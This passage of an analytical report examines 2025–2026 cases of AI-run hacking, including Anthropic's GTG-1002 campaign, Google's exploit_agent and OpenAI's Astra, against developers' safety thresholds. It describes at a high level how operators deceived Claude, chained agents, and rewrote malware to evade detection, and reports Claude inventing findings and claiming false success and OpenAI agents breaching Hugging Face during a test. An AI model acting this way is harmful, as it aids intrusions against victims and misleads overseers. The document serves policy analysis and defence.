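The criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic wrote that the model still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter a network and which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quoted Klein as saying at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic described the same case as one in which humans were "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if a person set the goals and Claude worked out the steps. But Anthropic was using terms like "end-to-end" loosely, which matters when comparing its cases with a capability threshold.

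Anthropic didn't say whether any of the organisations paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000 each, the criminal would have made $8.5 million, a tiny fraction of the losses that safety frameworks treat as severe. That sum doesn't include the harm to patients and others whose records the criminal stole.

### How GTG-1002 divided the work

Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its full account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

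Some accounts have exaggerated the campaign. CyberScoop reported that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said only that they tried to. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country". In its written testimony for the hearing, Anthropic said the targets belonged to foreign governments and global companies.

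Before the attacks, the group built an automated system around Claude Code. It broke each attack into tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, and used the results to decide what to assign next. The system connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models operate other software. The group misled Claude about its purpose.

The table shows how Claude and the operators divided the work at each stage.

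| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the system |
| Scouting | Mapped networks and listed possible weaknesses, at several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, and tested which systems they opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
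| Stealing data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Keeping records | Documented the stolen credentials, the systems it had found and the progress of the attack | Used the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

In one successful intrusion, Claude mapped the victim's whole internal network and identified its databases and other valuable systems without detailed guidance. It could also resume a campaign days later without an operator explaining what had already happened. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted from the first intrusion, so Claude's part may have been only the beginning of a longer spying operation.

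Anthropic gave typical times for two parts of an attack. Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it took Claude one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Stealing and analysing a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. In both cases, the operator's share of the total working time was about 1 to 14 per cent.

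These approvals let people control the most important decisions, but Claude did a lot before each one. It tested its attack code before asking for permission to use it. In the database example, it created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the data before the operator approved the final selection. An operator who refused at that point could limit what the group kept or did next, but Claude had already compromised the victim's systems.

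Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified under oath on 17 December 2025 that the company noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated detection system had prompted staff to investigate. They spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have remained active for more than three weeks.

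### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the company has described that work in different ways. The full report applies the figure to "tactical work", meaning the practical steps of an attack, while Anthropic's summary of the same title (2025) applies it to the whole campaign. Graham applied it once to the campaign's tasks and once to work that people would previously have done.

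Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. These are reasonable measures of how much Claude did, but they don't measure how much each contribution mattered. An operator's choice of target determines who gets hacked but takes only a moment, whereas a model may make thousands of requests searching a network without finding anything useful.

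The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the attack system, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and was done by people. Including it would make the human share larger, perhaps much larger. But the group could use the same system against every target, so the human work per attack would fall as the number of attacks grew. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore more useful as an estimate of AI's share of the work in each additional attack than of its share of the whole project.

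More concretely, Anthropic wrote in its summary that people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind that estimate, and the number of people needed would depend heavily on their skill.

Anthropic originally wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error matters because Anthropic had used the speed of the operation as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing each request, so it is good evidence that software was sending them. But simple software can also send requests quickly,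 so the rate is weaker evidence that Claude was making good decisions without help.

Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text. This suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining to a person how to hack, but it doesn't show how well Claude did the analysis.

### Invented results and ordinary tools

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham added that it had sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check its results carefully, which reduced the time they saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

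These errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded, as the computer scientist Toby Murray suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). He also doubted that the hackers could have made Claude Code work as reliably as Anthropic's account implied. But Anthropic hasn't explained why the other attempts failed, and the targets may have had good defences. If a "handful" means four or five, the group succeeded against about one target in seven. That could be a good result for spies if each failure took only a few minutes of an operator's time.

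The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available tools that security professionals use to test networks, such as network scanners and password crackers. It wrote code mainly to connect these tools to Claude. Graham told Congress that the campaign hadn't produced any fundamentally new attack techniques.

Guru and colleagues later concluded that GTG-1002 stood out from other banned users for how it had Claude link techniques together. They noted that MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that chooses and combines techniques by itself. An analyst who only counted techniques would therefore miss what was new about the campaign.

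### Against OpenAI's threshold

The wording of OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is a useful test here, although the threshold never applied to Claude. GTG-1002 came close to meeting the part about automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Claude did most of the work at nearly every stage, and the targets included large technology companies and government agencies, which presumably have decent defences. However, Anthropic didn't say how well protected the systems were that the group entered.

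Whether the campaign was automated "end to end" depends on whether the human approvals count against it. They mean it was not fully autonomous, but the threshold is about removing bottlenecks, and an approval that takes a few minutes hardly slows an attack. Checking Claude's false claims probably slowed this one more.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for the other route to High, which is automating the discovery and use of important flaws. According to Anthropic, Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and used that code in a live intrusion, with a person needed only to approve its use. On this account, GTG-1002 used Claude in roughly the way OpenAI had in mind when it defined High. Anthropic reported no zero-days or new attack strategies, so nothing in its account points to the Critical level.

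GTG-2002 is harder to classify. Its victims resembled those described in Google DeepMind's original threshold for opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, but that threshold required full automation, and a person directed the extortion campaign.

The hacking entry on Anthropic's watch list concerned "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". GTG-1002 fit the entry's description of automation, but it aimed to steal information rather than destroy anything.

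Neither case supports the fear that AI would turn beginners into dangerous hackers. GTG-1002 was well resourced and skilled enough to build a complicated attack system. GTG-2002 apparently worked alone but already had preferred methods, which it gave to Claude. Graham concluded that current models could help "dedicated, sophisticated groups". Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out similar attacks, but as of November 2025 this was a prediction.

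### What Anthropic's tests had suggested

Anthropic had good reason to expect that Claude could do much of this work. Graham testified that his team had been tracking the hacking abilities of AI models since late 2022, partly by giving them tasks one might give a human hacker. In 2023, models failed at most basic tasks. In 2024 they began to complete them reliably, and in 2025 they started to beat people in some competitions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Claude models before their release.

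In its November summary, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown that hacking abilities doubled in six months. It had expected further improvement, but was struck by how quickly hackers had used those abilities at scale. The company had underestimated how soon someone would combine these skills in a real operation, but the campaign didn't reveal a skill that it thought its models lacked.

It is harder to say whether the pre-release assessment of any particular model was wrong. Anthropic's November report names Claude Code but not the model running inside it, so outsiders can't compare the campaign with that model's test results. Tests of separate hacking tasks also don't measure what a skilled team can do by linking those tasks together. To learn what Claude could do inside a system like GTG-1002's, testers would have had to build a similar one.

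CyberScoop reported that a team at New York University had built a comparable system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants in a test on a live network. The agent was right about 82 per cent of the flaws it reported. These experiments make it more believable that Claude did the work Anthropic described, though they can't confirm what GTG-1002 did.

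### The missing technical evidence

Critics responded quickly to the November report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces an attacker leaves, such as the addresses of the computers used. Defenders search their own records for these traces to find out whether the same hackers have targeted them. Murray noted that American and allied agencies had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

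Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to make them public. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. Anthropic had also notified the affected organisations.

This reasonably answers the concern that victims and major defenders were left without help, but it does nothing for smaller organisations without such agreements or for researchers who wanted to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since become more open with this kind of evidence, and in September 2026 it published indicators for several other hacking groups.

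Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed that the methods were familiar, so the disagreement is about whether speed and scale make familiar methods more dangerous. Coates gave Congress figures that suggest they do. A 2025 Verizon study found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Hackers could begin mass attacks within a median of five days on flaws that a US government list identifies as already exploited. Defenders who are already too slow for existing attackers have good reason to worry about faster ones, even if the methods are the same.

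### Who was behind it

Outsiders also had no way to check that the Chinese state was responsible. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its report but gave almost no reasons. Klein and Graham later said that the group's targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and that its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The operators generally worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, had weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein told CyberScoop there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

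The working hours are weak evidence, because several countries share China's time zone. The holiday points more clearly to China, but not to its government, since private companies close for holidays too. The overlap with earlier state-sponsored hackers could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't examine it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use their own. She suggested they might have wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to the US government. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. Graham thought the group probably chose it for its programming skill and ability to work as an agent. Google and OpenAI had also found Chinese state-linked users on Gemini and ChatGPT, so GTG-1002's choice of an American model wasn't unusual.

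In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is less definite than its original wording, though the difference may be only stylistic. Anthropic also called the group GTG-10002 in that report. This is almost certainly GTG-1002, since Anthropic says it had reported on the group before, and the other labels in the report also have five digits.

### How autonomous it was

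Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she wrote that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened, or how reliable Claude's work had been. She argued that defenders would find it harder to prepare for the next attack without examples of prompts, code and failures.

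The full report partly answers this. It gives two examples of how long Claude and the operators spent on their tasks, and lists the decisions people still made. But it doesn't compare Claude with an ordinary automated tool. Security teams already used software without AI to scan thousands of addresses, so some of the 80 to 90 per cent may be work that hackers had automated years earlier. Claude's most distinctive contributions were probably interpreting the results, writing code to exploit a particular flaw and deciding which stolen data was valuable.

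Anthropic's report called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein was more careful, telling CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and still needed a human operator. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's description.

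### Whether Anthropic was promoting itself

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of having a political motive. The Stack reported that when Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the campaign, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies shape their industry's rules to benefit themselves, for example by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

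Anthropic used the case to argue for policies, with Graham asking Congress to expand government testing of AI models, improve the sharing of threat information, and keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic also promoted Claude as a tool for cyber defence in the November report. It said it published the report because other companies and governments needed to prepare for similar attacks, and because the abilities that made Claude useful to hackers also made it valuable to defenders.

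A commercial motive is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the account is false. The disclosure also embarrassed Anthropic, because it revealed that hackers had used its product to break into companies and government agencies for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed. LeCun worked for a competitor, so he wasn't a neutral critic either.

Most of the information that has emerged since November 2025 comes from Anthropic. Graham repeated the main claims under oath, which makes deliberate invention less likely but doesn't rule out mistakes in the estimates. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues, who also work for Anthropic and included Klein, added that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, in several countries. The best outside support is Google's November 2026 account of an unattended intrusion, which makes the general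 method more credible but doesn't confirm who GTG-1002 was or how much of the work Claude did.

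## How AI-run hacking spread in 2026

GTG-1002's operators had to build their own attack system, which was the hardest part of their campaign. By 2026, hackers could download similar frameworks, such as PentAGI, for free. These frameworks automate much of the work at each stage of an attack, and Anthropic found several groups running them or tools derived from them.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". State hackers used to have more staff and better tools than criminals or activists, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed this advantage. If Anthropic is right, AI has made less capable hackers dangerous, as developers feared when they wrote their safety frameworks.

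### Four groups that used Claude

The table compares four of the groups in the report.

| Group | Who they were | What AI did with little supervision | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group, linked to the known hacking group Midnight Blizzard | Rebuilt malware that security products had detected; renewed stolen access on a schedule. A person chose each target | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
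| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts and copied data, sometimes for days | Technology suppliers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | More than a terabyte from one supplier; data on about 200 customers of another |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, including two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws around the clock, scouted networks and collected public documents | About 50 organisations in many industries, and several governments | Students' and citizens' personal data; access to a retailer's live systems; new software flaws |
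| GTG-50029 | Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and checked possible flaws | 42 organisations connected with European politics | Internal access to at least 14 |

Hackers normally use a piece of malware until security companies learn to recognise it, then spend time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 instead had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools, and keep rewriting the tools until they went undetected. The operator mostly refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic thought skilled attackers could now get around new defences faster than defenders could build them, "at least in theory", but didn't say how often the rewritten malware went unnoticed on victims' computers.

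GTG-20006 was particularly interested in Ukrainian drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out the system's design. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to target particular guests. Microsoft had described the hotel attacks in July 2026, so a source outside Anthropic supports part of this case.

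ShinyHunters steals data in bulk and demands payment not to publish it. The suspected affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and left it to work out the details. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an affiliate started with one stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. The hackers took a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and at an airline they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

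CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the Changsha group's search for software flaws to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic wrote only that two of the operators were undergraduates and didn't say how many others there were. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic called the operation espionage but didn't say that a government had ordered it.

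The Changsha group's automated tools scouted organisations around the world, but Anthropic wrote that the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. But the group also took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic didn't explain this apparent conflict, though the automated tools may have taken the foreign data with little help from the operators.

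The hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist ran the attacks for a month using stolen API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and some of these records listed people's political opinions. Other stolen files named party donors and members, and some contained student applications from minors.

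The hacktivist then combined these files with data from older leaks and published a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with a particular political movement. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers. The search engine may have been the most harmful part of the campaign, and one person built it using mostly ordinary software engineering.

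### Fewer people, but not clearly less skill

These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, but weaker evidence that it gives amateurs the abilities of experts, because few of the attackers were clearly amateurs. GTG-20006 appears to have been a state espionage group. The two students in Changsha were studying computer and communication engineering, and one was close to working in the field professionally. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts.

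Of these attackers, the hacktivist is the most likely to have been unsophisticated. Anthropic presented the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but said little about what this person could do before using Claude. The hacktivist built a scanner for finding exposed API keys, attacked a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and set traps that would reinfect victims' systems when they were restored from backups. The hacktivist may have relied on Claude for most of the skill this required, or may have been a good programmer who used Claude to work faster. The North Korean remote workers' elementary questions suggested that they couldn't do their jobs without AI, but Anthropic reported no similar evidence about the hacktivist.

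The ShinyHunters case provides some better evidence. Anthropic wrote that the operators often may not have understood the systems they had entered, and left those details to the AI. One operator also carelessly exposed a server's address and several passwords, but experienced criminals make such mistakes too. Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts also supports Anthropic's claim. It found that more low- and mid-skill users were turning to Claude for live operations.

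The attacks were also less sophisticated than the claim implies. They relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and Anthropic acknowledged that none used an entirely new technique. However, reaching that many victims, building custom tools and working at that speed used to require a well-staffed group. The hacktivist succeeded against one third of the targets, a much higher rate than GTG-1002's handful out of about 30, but political parties and media outlets probably have weaker defences than large technology companies.

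The evidence better supports the claim that large attacks no longer require large teams. That still matters to investigators, who used to treat a big, well-equipped campaign as a sign of state backing, and to anyone who used to be too minor a target to interest a well-staffed group.

### The decisions people kept

Most of the hacking operations in the report used AI to run or coordinate attacks, not just to answer questions. But people still chose most of the targets, decided how to make money from stolen data, and reviewed the results. The exceptions were narrower tasks. GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone involved, and the Changsha group had 13 agents that regularly collected documents from public websites, including American military sites.

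Anthropic also warned that more autonomous operations are not necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step. For example, GTG-20006 stole sensitive military technology, and a person chose each of its targets. An agent collecting public documents needs less supervision but does far less damage.

Anthropic said AI reduces the labour and skill needed for each campaign but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. For example, a small company that could pay only $2,000 isn't worth a week of a hacker's time, but it might be worth ten minutes. If Anthropic is right, AI should lead to more attacks on small organisations before it leads to worse attacks on large ones.

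### AI-assisted zero-days

A zero-day is especially valuable to hackers because the victim can't yet install a fix. OpenAI built much of its Critical threshold around AI finding zero-days, so these cases are the most direct test of that fear, though the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Case | Evidence for the flaw | Use against victims |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals planning mass attacks (Google, May 2026) | Google reported the flaw to the software's maker | Google may have prevented it |
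| Changsha group: a major security product | The group reproduced several flaws in its own laboratory | None reported |
| Changsha group: network devices | More than a dozen "possible" zero-days in one month | The group tried to attack such devices, but it is unclear which flaws it used |
| Lone hacktivist: WordPress | Anthropic called the flaw previously undocumented | At least four websites |

Google's case in May was the first in which its analysts believed attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a previously unknown flaw. Several well-known criminal groups were working together on a mass attack. Their code let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems.

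Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the attack code. The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's argument that AI also helped find the flaw rests partly on the type of flaw. The developers had built in an exception that contradicted their own security rule. Conventional scanners often miss such mistakes because the program runs normally, while language models are fairly good at detecting code that contradicts its purpose. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that AI helped find the flaw.

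The Changsha group's operation was much larger. Its agents took apart the software of security products and network devices, suggested possible flaws, wrote attack code, tested it on copies in a laboratory, and revised it until it worked. Anthropic reported that the group found several previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in one major security product and confirmed them in its laboratory. A separate search of network devices produced more than a dozen findings in one month, but Anthropic called these only possible zero-days. AI tools often report flaws that turn out not to exist, so the number of real flaws may have been much smaller. Anthropic doesn't mention any confirmation from the products' makers.

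The hacktivist's WordPress attack is the clearest example of someone using a new flaw against real victims with AI's help. Claude helped develop and debug the attack code in a single session. The hacktivist gave the instructions, so the attack doesn't contradict Google's September statement that it hadn't seen attackers find and exploit zero-days without human involvement.

Other groups were doing similar research on a smaller scale or with less success. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code worked. Google thought that building the group's collection of attack code would have been impractical without AI. Most of this work concerned publicly known flaws, which many organisations are slow to fix.

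### From prompting to autonomy

In February 2026, Google was still reporting mostly productivity gains for attackers in scouting, deception and malware development. Google titled its September report *From Prompting to Autonomy* to describe how attackers' use of AI had changed.

In the main example, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to launch a campaign to steal passwords and other credentials from many victims. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and the chatbot planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. Mitchell reports that it scanned for targets and fixed problems with little manual input. According to ITPro, this let the attacker work at a scale and speed usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups.

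This is the closest Google's reports come to supporting Anthropic's claim about unsophisticated attackers, because the prompt was simple. But the attacker had already broken into a cloud system and prepared a playbook of instructions. An amateur who bought or copied the same playbook might have done as well, but some of the skill would then have come from whoever wrote it. The six-hour figure measures how quickly the attacker set up and launched the campaign, not how much the attacker stole.

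According to CyberInsider, Google's report drew on break-ins that its Mandiant staff had investigated as well as activity on Google's own platforms. The report is a useful check on Anthropic's findings because the two companies reached similar conclusions from different kinds of evidence.

State-linked groups were also moving toward AI-run hacking, though several were still experimenting. In May, Google described a group, probably Chinese, that used two agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework stored what it learned about its targets, so it could choose its next tool by itself. By September, two other groups linked to China were trying to build their own systems, according to Mitchell. One wanted Gemini's help designing a system that could observe a network and choose its own next steps.

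Google's November report described an unattended attack system that Google called exploit_agent. Otto reports that it used both leading AI models and models running on the hackers' own machines. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they had targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education. The hackers also had a script that removed other attackers' backdoors from a victim's system.

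This was a real advance in autonomy, but exploit_agent worked from published fixes, so the flaws it attacked were no longer zero-days. It also left obvious traces, which made it better suited to criminals seeking speed than to spies seeking stealth. Google called the report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, and on the same day published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based defence product. Google therefore had a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, as Anthropic did in 2025.

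exploit_agent comes close to Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold for fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google's analysts reported the system about seven months after Google DeepMind had published a framework without that threshold. The match isn't exact, because the threshold applied to a single model and exploit_agent combined several. It is also unclear how well the French websites were protected.

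### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Government evidence supports the view that AI made attacks more common but not fundamentally different. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illicitly resold access. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

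The British finding is valuable because the agency doesn't sell AI models and has no reason to make them look powerful. It matches Anthropic's conclusion that the methods were familiar and Google's that automation was spreading. It doesn't show how many additional attacks succeeded, and more persistent attackers may just have made more attempts against well-protected systems.

Installing fixes in time may also become harder. Defenders could prevent an attack by exploit_agent if they installed each fix before the system reached them, but it could start work as soon as the fix was public, and many organisations were already slow to install fixes in 2025.

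However, fast attacks don't always work. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of pieces of supposed attack code appeared within days. Otto reports that most of it didn't work and that AI had probably written it. Defenders and hackers still have to sort through such code to find the examples that work.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier that year and eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping hackers find flaws, but the count includes all exploited zero-days, whether or not AI was involved, and August may have been an unusual month. Investigators may also have become better at detecting these attacks, partly by using AI themselves.

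### OpenAI's judgements about its models

While hackers were automating attacks with existing models, OpenAI was finding that its newer ones were much better at hacking. In December 2025, the company began planning for any new model to reach the level it calls High. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described a High model as one that could either develop a working zero-day attack against a well-defended system or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion.

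The second part of that description is easier to meet than the April 2025 framework's wording, which required a model to automate an operation. Claude's work for GTG-1002, which Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, would probably have counted as meaningful help. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that models could now work by themselves for longer, which could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out attacks. This prediction was fairly accurate for 2026, at least about what small groups could do.

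In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

OpenAI had another reason for caution because, earlier that summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra wasn't one of the models involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run. The incident showed that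 an OpenAI model could break into a real company without a person choosing the target, though it wasn't misuse, since no malicious user was involved.

On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attack code for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

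In the published examples, Astra successfully attacked a browser and an operating system. A Critical model must succeed against many well-protected systems, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. That inference seems reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the hardest kinds of software to attack. The tests gave Astra access that ordinary users don't get.

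Despite Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI judged by September that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's general release on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

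In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12, although OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts. None of the attacks described here is known to have involved Astra, but it had been available for only about ten weeks when Google published its November report, which is too short a time to judge whether the safeguards work.

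### Thresholds and the models hackers used

The hacking cases Anthropic reported all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable or Mythos models, and pointed to safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Those safeguards may have worked, but Anthropic also released Mythos only in April 2026, so attackers couldn't have used it in the first months the report covers. Attackers may also have preferred models that were easier to get and already good enough.

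Hackers didn't need Anthropic's strongest models to break into dozens of organisations, which is a problem for any policy that focuses on each new, more capable model. A developer usually tests a model before release, but hackers keep improving their tools afterwards. A model that could only help a person write scripts when it came out might run much of an attack a year later, once somebody has built a good software framework around it. To catch this, developers would have to retest older models with the tools hackers currently use, even if the models haven't changed.

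The Changsha group's automated search for flaws also nearly meets OpenAI's High threshold, and it ran on Claude models below Anthropic's strongest class. Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold, so it didn't require the company to decide whether these models had crossed one.

Defenders of the current approach can fairly reply that the thresholds are about severe harm. The thefts of 2026 were serious for the victims, but none is known to have come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Attackers with unrestricted access to a model like Astra might have done far worse. Restricting the strongest models could be part of why the damage wasn't greater, though it is hard to prove that a safeguard prevented harm.

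A developer's restrictions also apply only to its own models. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that hackers might be able to misuse any leading model. exploit_agent ran partly on models that no developer could switch off, and the British agency found attackers using cheap open models. As open models improve, they will probably gain abilities that developers now restrict, so holding back the strongest model only delays the danger. OpenAI plans to use some of that time to give more defenders access to Astra's hacking abilities, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

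## Biological weapons

All three companies' safety frameworks have covered biological weapons since their first versions, but there is very little published evidence of people misusing AI in this area. Most of it comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five cases. The people involved were working scientists, whereas Anthropic had designed its safeguards mainly to stop novices.

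### The attacks Anthropic prepared for

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an attack by a person or small group with modest resources who wants to kill many people. They lack the skill to make a weapon that already exists, so they rely on an AI model for the expertise. Anthropic expects the work to take months and thinks someone without training would need to ask for help dozens of times. Its safeguards are therefore meant more to stop a model from giving reliable help throughout a long project than to block every useful answer.

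In Anthropic's other scenario, a well-funded team that includes experts uses a model to develop a new weapon. The team would have to break international law, make the weapon, and then release it, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic thought each step was plausible but the whole sequence was highly unlikely. It still prioritised the threat, partly because defences against such weapons are hard to build.

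Past terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons were rare and caused limited casualties, so Anthropic's concern is mostly a prediction about what AI will change. The company considers chemical weapons less likely than biological weapons to cause a catastrophe, because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

There is even less public evidence about chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given a little help towards chemical weapons in some of Anthropic's tests. These results show that the models don't always refuse when they should, but not that anyone outside the company has used them this way.

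### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic switched on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are AI models that check prompts and answers in real time. At first they blocked only a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security to make the model hard for most attackers to steal.

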